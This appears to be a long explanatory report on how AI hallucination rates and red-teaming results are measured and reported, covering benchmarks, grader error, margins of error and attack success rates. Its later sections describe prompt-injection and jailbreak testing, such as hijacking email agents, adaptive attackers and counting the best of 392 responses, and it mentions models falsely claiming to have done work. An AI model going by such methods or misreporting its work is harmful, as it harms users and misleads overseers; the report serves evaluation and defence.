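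A test with thousands of questions usually relies on a model to grade the replies, so the choice of grader matters. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried. Replacing a grader can make little difference. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved some of its grading to a newer model in August, most models' scores on the overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. But that index averages many tests, so the effect on any one of them could have been larger.

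A grader's mistakes matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 3% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of the good summaries. The published rate would be about 4.3%, and nearly half of the flagged summaries would contain no hallucination. Two models with published rates of 3% and 4% might then differ only in how often their writing style leads to grading errors.

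A model may give a different answer when asked the same question again. A model that is right 98% of the time might always fail on the same 2% of questions, or it might have a 2% chance of failing on any question each time it is asked. In the second case, it would answer about 92% of questions correctly four times in a row, and about 82% ten times in a row. An ordinary accuracy score would be 98% in both cases. The score can also be very stable while individual answers change. When Jackson and colleagues ran their benchmark ten times on a sample of models, the index scores barely changed.

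### What current benchmarks are good for

AA-Omniscience is most useful to a business that needs a model to recall specialist facts, or to recognise when it should look something up. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

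In the current results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to get 21% right, its hallucination rate by the benchmark's formula must be around 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. The model with the best overall score is thus in much the same position as model A, and would look poor in a headline about hallucination rates alone. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Its name suggests that it is tiny by current standards, and a model that small can't store many specialist facts, so its low rate probably comes from often declining to answer.

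There is little sign here that companies trained their models on the public test questions, even by accident. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, and the models did slightly better on the private ones. Buyers should look at the results for their own field, since models from three companies led the six fields at launch.

A company that wants summaries of its own documents would learn more from the leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and tells it to summarise them using only the information supplied. Vectara's detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara leaves refusals out of the calculation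 and publishes a separate answer rate, so readers can spot a model that avoids difficult articles.

When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, with longer and harder articles than before, hallucination rates rose sharply. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These models are now old, but it is still interesting that stronger models did worse than a small, cheap one. Perhaps models that reason at length add their own conclusions, which Vectara's instructions forbid. Jackson and colleagues cited Gemini 2.5 Flash, a close relative of Flash-Lite, as an example of a knowledgeable but unreliable model, which suggests that staying faithful to a document and knowing when to abstain are largely separate skills.

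Vectara also found higher rates for longer articles. Its instructions allow a summary to be up to 20% as long as the original, so longer articles can have longer summaries, with more claims to get wrong. A business with short, simple documents should therefore see a lower rate of bad summaries than the overall rate.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, an independent British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers marked the responses to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described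 rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

Short factual questions with a single answer rarely catch that last kind of error. A statement about English rules can be true and still mislead someone in Scotland, and it takes a grader who knows the subject to notice. Grading by hand keeps the test small. With 22 questions, Full Fact can show how chatbots go wrong but can't reliably estimate how often. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full, so others can check its judgements.

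A business that wants to automate a simple task and run it thousands of times unchecked needs to know how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), which Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026, tested this by giving 18 models 544 easy prompts in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test counts wrong answers of every kind, including failures to follow instructions, so its results are not hallucination rates in the narrow sense.

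The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also grouped repeated attempts and related versions of a prompt, and counted a group as a success only if the model was right every time. By that measure, the five models succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of groups. The best result was 92.4%, and the worst of 12 representative models scored 18.6%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google published the test even though a rival leads it, which is mildly reassuring about the test's fairness.

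The best model's 7.6% failure rate is the share of prompt groups in which it made at least one mistake, so Rojas is too pessimistic in concluding that it gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues also built each group around a prompt that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong in four attempts, so the test leaves out the many easy questions that those models always got right. And 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. A business that automates a simple text task should therefore expect a failure rate below 7.6%, though it would need to repeat its own task many times to measure it.

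## How companies report hallucination rates

OpenAI briefly lowered GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, then restored the original figure. It first published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, and then withdrew it. When the post returned late that afternoon, it gave the lower rate for Astra and listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 9.4% instead of 12.2%. Forlini reports that OpenAI blamed the withdrawal first on a bug and then on an internet outage. It later said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it.

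OpenAI attributed the changes in the figures to last-minute fixes and ordinary variation. Chance alone is unlikely to explain them, because a new run would rarely produce exactly 4.2% and 12.2% again. More likely, OpenAI had two sets of results and switched between them. Both models' rates also fell together, as they would if the two sets came from different settings or graders.

OpenAI went back to the higher rate for Astra, and some of its other revisions raised the scores of Anthropic's models, so there is little sign that it was simply choosing the most flattering numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a result. OpenAI now does this for one cybersecurity score in the post, with a footnote that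 gives both figures and a reason for the difference, but the hallucination rates have no footnote.

### What the 4.2% measured

The launch post lists the two rates in a table of alignment results, in a row labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark". They probably don't come from the system card's one hallucination test, which used conversations that users had flagged.

Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities and available tools. Dividing 12.2 by 4.2 gives 2.9, which fits, whereas the afternoon's figures would have given 4.7. The row's position in the table also fits, because the system card treats factual errors in a separate section from alignment. OpenAI doesn't say which test the row refers to, so the link to this evaluation is an inference.

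If it is right, the 4.2% counts false claims that Astra made about itself, such as claiming to have checked a database that it couldn't open. Such claims matter a great deal to someone who delegates work to the model. But the figure then wouldn't show how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong, which is what most people would take "hallucination rate" to mean.

The system card doesn't clearly identify the benchmark. It has two similar tests, one that measures misleading reports about coding work and one that checks whether the model admits that its search tool is unavailable. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did four times worse than Astra on the first and ten times worse on the second, so neither matches. The Stanford researchers complained that the card omits even the number of test items, but it may omit the benchmark entirely.

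According to the post's general disclaimer, scores are "the maximum at any effort". For a measure on which lower is better, the maximum would be the worst result, but OpenAI presumably means the best. If so, customers who use other effort settings may see more than 4.2%.

### Why the number of test items matters

A test uses a sample of the questions someone could ask, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different rate. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a measured rate of 4.2%, the margin is about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 6%. With 5,000 items, the margin is about 0.6 points and the range narrows to 3.6% to 4.8%.

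The number of items also affects how plausible OpenAI's explanation for the revisions is. With 500 items, 4.2% is 21 failures and 2% is 10. Two separate samples would differ by that much about one time in twenty, even if neither the model nor the test had changed. With 5,000 items, the counts would be 210 and 100, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Repeated runs on the same items should vary even less than separate samples, because the hard items are hard every time.

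The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate. With 500 items, the 8-point difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so Astra would still be clearly better. Astra was also well ahead in every version of the post. A buyer could use the ranking to choose between the two, at least for whatever the test measures, but could not rely on the 4.2% to predict how many errors to expect.

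Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI does report 1,810 attacks in one test of malicious instructions, 54,218 tasks in a simulation of coding work, and 95% intervals for its jailbreak results. It could have added an item count to the hallucination results in one line. Even then, the margin of error would cover only random variation in the sample. Grading mistakes, or questions unlike the ones customers ask, can make a reported rate wrong by much more than that margin.

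### Conversations that users had flagged

The Astra card's hallucination test uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported an error. OpenAI removes identifying details, then measures how often the new model's responses contain any factual error, which it calls the response-level hallucination rate, and how often they repeat the error the user reported.

As OpenAI warns, these rates don't represent everyday use, because of how it chose the conversations. Suppose an old model makes an error in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and users report 50 of those. A test built from those 50 contains only conversations in which the old model failed. A new model might make errors in 20% of them but in fewer than 5% of ordinary conversations.

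The same selection can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but only 30 of those questions are the same. On a test made from the old model's 100 errors, the new model would fail 30% of the time and the old one nearly always, although the two are equally reliable. OpenAI says the conversations come from its "prior models" but does not name them. If many come from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison favours Astra, and the count of repeated errors favours it most. If they come from models older than both, the bias is much smaller.

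Users also report only the errors they notice, so a wrong capital city will appear in such a test more often than a subtly wrong account of a tax rule, which may do more damage. The test's strengths are that it uses questions people actually asked and remains difficult for models that do well on easier benchmarks.

OpenAI reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on this material, and gives the rates in a chart. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, so someone who already ran the older model at high effort will probably gain less than that phrase suggests. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported a smaller improvement on the same kind of test. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, but repeated errors that users had reported significantly less often. This is the pattern to expect if some of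 the conversations came from GPT-5.5.

### Other ways to report the same thing

OpenAI used to publish more useful results. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, covered open-ended factual questions with and without web browsing. In both settings, GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as the older o3. A hospital that blocks web access needs the results without browsing, and someone using ChatGPT at home needs the results with it. In its description of the user-flagged test, OpenAI doesn't say whether the models could browse.

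The GPT-5 card also included results on SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions, and Kalai and colleagues quote the full breakdown for two small models. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The older model looks better if only accuracy is reported. The newer model was still wrong on 54% of the questions it tried to answer.

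In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared two versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA. The hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. OpenAI reported that the test had four thousand questions, so readers can work out that the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points and that the increase is probably real, though small. Because the questions are public, outsiders can also run the test, but the questions can end up in a model's training data. Few people use a chatbot mainly for trivia, which also limits what the test shows about ordinary use.

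OpenAI's models did improve in the eleven months between that 52% and the 4.2% of September 2026, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of test.

Anthropic divides answers into correct, incorrect and unsure, which allows a similar calculation for Claude Opus 5. If its 11% rise in accuracy and 6% rise in hallucinations are both percentage points of all questions, abstentions fell by 17 points. Assuming the model's other answers stayed the same, it was right on about two-thirds of the questions it newly attempted. The change is a net gain of 5 points if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but a net loss of 7 points if a wrong answer does three times as much harm.

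Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, reported 72.1% accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The card listed hallucinations as a known limitation but gave no rate, so the remaining 27.9% could be mostly wrong answers or mostly abstentions. The difference matters to a buyer because an abstention wastes a little time, while a confident error may go unnoticed. Of the three companies' formats, the three-way split into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions is the most useful for closed questions, because readers can calculate any of the usual rates from it.

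### What "X% fewer hallucinations" tells a buyer

Companies often advertise a relative reduction in errors. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave responses with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking, according to AINews' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work*. In this case the underlying rates are also available, because Aigazine took them from OpenAI's system card, which covers the share of individual claims that were false and the share of responses with at least one major error. A company could write several different headlines from these rates.

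| What is counted, and the older model | Older model | GPT-5.2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% |
| Responses with a major error, GPT-5.1 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 34% |
| False claims, GPT-5 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 27% |
| Responses with a major error, GPT-5 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 21% |

GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so part of GPT-5.2's improvement only reversed that decline. A customer switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 would have seen 1.5 fewer bad responses per hundred, which is useful but would hardly change how carefully anyone needs to check the responses.

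Sometimes the base rate is missing. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* repeats OpenAI's claim of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous Instant model on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The practical effect of that reduction depends on how often the older model was wrong. If it got 10% of its claims wrong, a law firm would go from 100 false claims per thousand to about 48, and would still have to check everything. If it got 1% wrong, the firm would go from 10 to about 5, and might decide that spot checks were enough.

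A relative figure helps a buyer who has measured the older model on their own work. A firm that found errors in 4% of its claims could expect about 2% after switching, if its prompts resemble OpenAI's. The reduction OpenAI reported depends on the prompts, and was only 37.3% for user-flagged conversations.

A model can also make fewer errors by giving shorter answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its answers on the medical benchmark HealthBench were about 45% shorter. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being false and an answer shrinks from 20 claims to 11. The share of answers with an error then falls from 18% to about 10%, even though each claim is just as likely to be false. Concise answers may be better, but a buyer should know how much of the drop in errors comes from shorter answers. Astra's answers on HealthBench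 were about as long as its predecessor's, so length probably doesn't explain its improvement.

Launch posts don't cover hallucination consistently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September, has a heading for factuality, but the company's November post for GPT-6.2 doesn't. The missing heading is only weak evidence that the results were disappointing.

### Error rates from real use

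Most readers would like to know what share of ordinary answers contains an error, and OpenAI has come close to publishing this. In its GPT-5.2 tests, 5.8% of responses contained a major error. This was a fair estimate for everyday use of that model because the tests used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. By July 2026, the hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 card contained only the user-flagged test.

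The same card does have forecasts based on real conversations, in its sections on disallowed content and misaligned behaviour. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated judge then labelled the new replies, and OpenAI reported the results per 100,000, such as about 8.6 expected violations of its harassment policy.

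One of the categories is fabricated facts. OpenAI implies that these became more common with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model did slightly better on the user-flagged test. OpenAI adds that the overall rate is very low and that the judge for this category is known to be imprecise. Both results could be right, because the judge checks the model's written reasoning for misalignment. It therefore probably catches deliberate invention more often than honest mistakes, which are likely to be far more common.

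The main argument for publishing hallucination rates from real use is that they describe what customers will experience. They can also expose kinds of error that nobody thought to test for, and a company can't easily train a model to do well on conversations that haven't happened yet. Outsiders can't produce these figures because only the company has the conversations.

Privacy is the most obvious objection. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images. People with medical or legal questions may be less likely to give that permission, so the sample may contain too few of the conversations where errors matter most. A company also can't publish the conversations, so outsiders would have to trust its grading.

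Grading is difficult even for the company. Real questions have no answer key, and many replies mix facts with advice and opinion. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI asked people to check claims its automated grader had assessed, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader was often better at spotting errors than the people were. OpenAI may be right, but the correct hallucination rate remains somewhat uncertain.

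At rates as low as those in OpenAI's forecasts, false alarms can outnumber real errors. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies contain an invented fact, and the judge catches them all but also wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand. It would flag about 110 replies, about 100 of them false alarms. A new model that invented facts half as often would still score about 105. Readers would see almost no improvement, and the score might even get worse if the new model's style caused slightly more false alarms.

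Rates from real use are also hard to compare. When a model improves, people bring it harder questions, which can raise its error rate. OpenAI's method avoids this by giving both models the same conversations, but this makes the test somewhat less realistic. When OpenAI tested the method by having GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Companies also have different customers. A company whose users are mostly doctors could look worse than one whose users mostly want recipes, so it may not want to be the first to publish its rate.

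These are good reasons to publish the sample and the grader's accuracy along with the rate, but weaker reasons to withhold the rate, especially for a company that has already published one for an earlier model. Measuring it needn't be prohibitively expensive. If the true rate is near 6%, people could check a random sample of 1,000 conversations by hand and get within about 1.5 percentage points of it. That estimate would be too rough to rank two close competitors, but a business could use it to judge whether to expect an error in roughly one answer in twenty or one in a hundred.

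## What red-teaming results can show

Red-teaming tests what happens when someone tries to make a model fail, for example by tricking it into leaking a customer's emails, whereas hallucination rates mostly describe normal use. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s used "red teams" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security experts borrowed the idea, and AI companies took it from them. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

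A red team can produce a list of failures, a measured rate, or both. The rate is usually an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed within a stated number of attempts. One documented failure proves that the failure can happen, however unusual the method that caused it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and accept it. They object that people often compare attack success rates, without good grounds, to argue that one system is safer than another.

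### Why finding nothing proves little

If testers attack a system 300 times and never succeed, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, they would still see no successes about 5% of the time (0.99^300). This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

A 1% success rate is dangerous if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A system could block every attack in a 300-trial test and still have a 1% success rate per attempt.

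The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is a good result, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. OpenAI's tests of dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, show why independence matters. An automated attacker made 2,638 attempts to hijack dots with malicious emails, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.1% per attempt. But they came in 100 chains, each made up of successive versions of one email, so each chain should probably count as one trial. The upper bound is then about 3% per chain.

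Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when they asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. It doesn't say whether the human or the automated testing came first, so the automated attacker may have faced an already improved version. Even so, a reader who saw only the automated result could easily have concluded that nothing needed fixing.

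### What "8.5% within 15 attempts" means

The Astra system card also reports how well the model withstands prompt injection, or hidden malicious instructions. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 curated attacks from competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company.

The 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours in the test, such as making an unauthorised payment. It is not the share of individual attacks that worked. The average could be 8.5% because every behaviour had that chance, or because 15 attempts were always enough for about one behaviour in twelve and never enough for the rest. In the second case, a business that could block those few behaviours by other means would be nearly safe from these attacks.

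Readers can't safely work out the rate for a single attempt either. It would be about 0.6% if attempts were independent and all behaviours equally vulnerable, but it is higher if some behaviours are much easier to trigger than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Under the same assumptions, the one-attempt rate would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Presumably some targets were so hard that trying again after many failures rarely helped.

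The same success rate can also mean very different things depending on how many attempts it covers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, whereas Astra's covers 15 attempts. Someone who made 15 independent attempts at Gemini's rate would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once.

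An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 8,648 passed, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off, so participants would probably have found many more in a longer competition.

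Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from the competition by sampling attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. If Gray Swan chose the 1,810 attacks in a similar way, they are much stronger than an average attempt. But nobody designed them for Astra, and an attacker who studied Astra's responses might do better. Gray Swan gives AI companies the attacks that succeeded against their models so that the companies can improve those models. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the test whether Astra was trained on any of the 1,810 attacks.

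The 8.5% also doesn't measure the chance that a customer's agent will be hijacked, which depends on how often anyone tries. Participants in the competition could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually know less. The comparison between models is probably the most useful part of the result for a buyer. Astra was clearly harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled and doesn't specify whether GPT-5.6 Sol had them too. Claude Opus 5 did better still, with a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. If the two companies used the same attacks and similar safeguards, Opus 5 is the better choice for a business worried mainly about prompt injection.

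### What else changes the rate

OpenAI's internal tests show a larger improvement. Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. Part of the difference may come from counting single attempts instead of 15. The choice of attacker probably matters more. OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train Astra, while Gray Swan's come from competitions that anyone could enter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says that OpenAI's percentages describe results in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

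Fixed attacks can also exaggerate progress when they were designed to defeat older models. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of prompts seeking high-risk biological help, while Astra refused 97.3%, with a 95% interval of 95.6% to 98.7%. OpenAI had made the prompts by instructing attacker models to break its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was almost bound to do badly, as the company acknowledges. OpenAI produced half the prompts with an attacker that it had kept out of training, which makes Astra's score more convincing.

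Adaptive attackers change their approach based on the model's answers. In OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test, against attackers quite different from those used in training. This result matters more than the 97.3% for readers worried about determined attackers.

OpenAI ran both jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, so the results make the product look weaker than it is, but they help show what would happen if someone got past the filters. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, describes red-teaming as emulating real attacks on whole systems, which goes beyond running safety benchmarks on the model alone. A company that follows this approach would also need to publish results with the safeguards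 on.

Anthropic has published prompt injection rates with and without safeguards. These are some of its figures for two older models, as VentureBeat reported them.

| Model and setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
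| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding environment | Off | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding environment | On | 1 | 2.09% |

Anthropic could have truthfully advertised a 0% attack success rate for Opus 4.6, but that figure would have badly misled a customer who let the model operate a graphical interface. The figures for Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat also reported, show that in coding, safeguards blocked most of the single attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Safeguards helped much less against 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface.

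Red-teaming results also depend on the instructions testers receive. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI model make 22,500 attacks on five target models, including itself, and varied only the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. The instructions came from only five templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of these gaps. There is stronger evidence for the effect of the kind of harm named in the instructions, because the researchers varied it deliberately. On average, changing it shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). A company may therefore find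 few failures because of the kinds of harm it told testers to look for.

Comparisons also fail when testers count successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study by Huang and colleagues in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The study judged the new method by the best of 392 responses to each request, and the older one by a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 has a 98% chance of including at least one harmful response.

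Someone must also decide what counts as harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" political requests from another study against OpenAI's policy, they found that only one would clearly break it. A dispute over Claude Fable 5 was also about what counts as harmful. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that some of the responses didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic may be right, but it was judging a complaint about its own product. Its conclusion would be more persuasive if, before the dispute began, it had published the standard it applied.

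### Effort, findings and fixes

Companies often describe how much red-teaming they did. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated jailbreak testing of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and that four private firms also looked for jailbreaks. These figures make it less likely that the testing was a formality. They matter most when testers find nothing, because finding nothing in six months is much better evidence than finding nothing in an afternoon. But a company could also use that much compute to repeat attacks that have no chance of working.

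OpenAI tells readers less about what the testers found. In its own searches, it found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and it put mitigations in place. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how many of the mitigations held when testers tried again. The four firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get around the company's policies, and OpenAI then considered how much of the model's ability survived. Those priorities are sensible, because a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to do anything useful isn't very dangerous. But readers can't tell whether the firms found nothing or a dozen lesser problems.

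OpenAI made the search easier for its testers than it would be for ordinary attackers. Its internal red team could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and the outside firms could see which layer of safeguards had blocked them. This access makes the lack of qualifying jailbreaks more reassuring, though it would be more reassuring still if the outside firms could publish without OpenAI's approval.

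A more informative report could be very short. For example, a company could write that its testers found 14 jailbreaks, five of them serious, that it fixed 12, and that ten of the fixes held when the testers tried again. Readers would then know that four jailbreaks still worked, and could ask how many of those were serious. The second round of testing should include variations on the original attacks, because a fix may block only the exact wording the testers used. OpenAI tested variations of known attacks on Astra's cyber safeguards, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. SecureBio's later report on GPT-6.2 Astra comes closer to the example above, since it describes a weakness, OpenAI's update and the result of the new test.

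Fixes can also make a product less useful. When SecureBio tested the first Astra's biological safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so a biologist with ordinary questions would have been refused nearly five times as often. Better protection may justify the extra refusals, but a company that published only the first pair of figures would be hiding them.

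### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues' 2024 study is the best-known criticism of AI red-teaming. It examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early versions of Claude, and found little agreement about what red-teaming was for or how to do it. Many had vague goals. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to attack wherever success was easy, so harder areas may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and there was often too little detail to judge whether the company had fixed the problems.

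"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every concern about a model's safety "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without making them much safer. The paper still treated red-teaming as useful, because in all six cases it examined, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

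Every exercise found problems, and none led the company to withhold the model. This is weaker evidence that the exercises were for show than it may seem. Companies may have fixed the worst problems before release, and a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report on it, so such cases would rarely appear in a sample drawn from public reports. A better sign that an exercise was for show is that no possible result would have changed the company's plans. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for organisers, including what level of risk is acceptable. A company that answers this question before testing will find it much harder to explain away a bad result.

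Reporting of attack success rates has improved since then. VentureBeat says that for years no one quantified the risk of prompt injection. Anthropic now breaks down its rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI publishes confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and tests against some attackers that it kept out of training. Both companies report results on Gray Swan's benchmark, so buyers can at least roughly compare them. OpenAI also requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them internally.

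Reporting of findings and fixes has improved less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting of outside assessments as inconsistent, and cites analyses that found its quality had declined. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts AI red-teaming with red-teaming in computer security, which has a strong culture of reporting weaknesses so that they get fixed. The short safety summaries that most readers see can still be vague. OpenAI's overview of Astra calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate. The claim is true, but a company about to give an agent access to its bank account should also know the 8.5% figure.

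### Does publishing findings help attackers?

The strongest reason to withhold red-teaming results is that attackers can read them too. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards and omits details from the public version that it thinks could help attackers. The concern is serious because an attack on one model may work on others. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of 41 harmful behaviours and across several families of models. Publishing such an attack could endanger the customers of other companies that don't know about it.

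Software companies have faced this problem for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. *FLARE-AI* (2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders has improved security and greatly sped up companies' fixes. OpenAI follows a similar practice when its models find flaws in other people's software. After Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in tests, OpenAI told the affected developers and withheld the product names while the flaws might still be unfixed.

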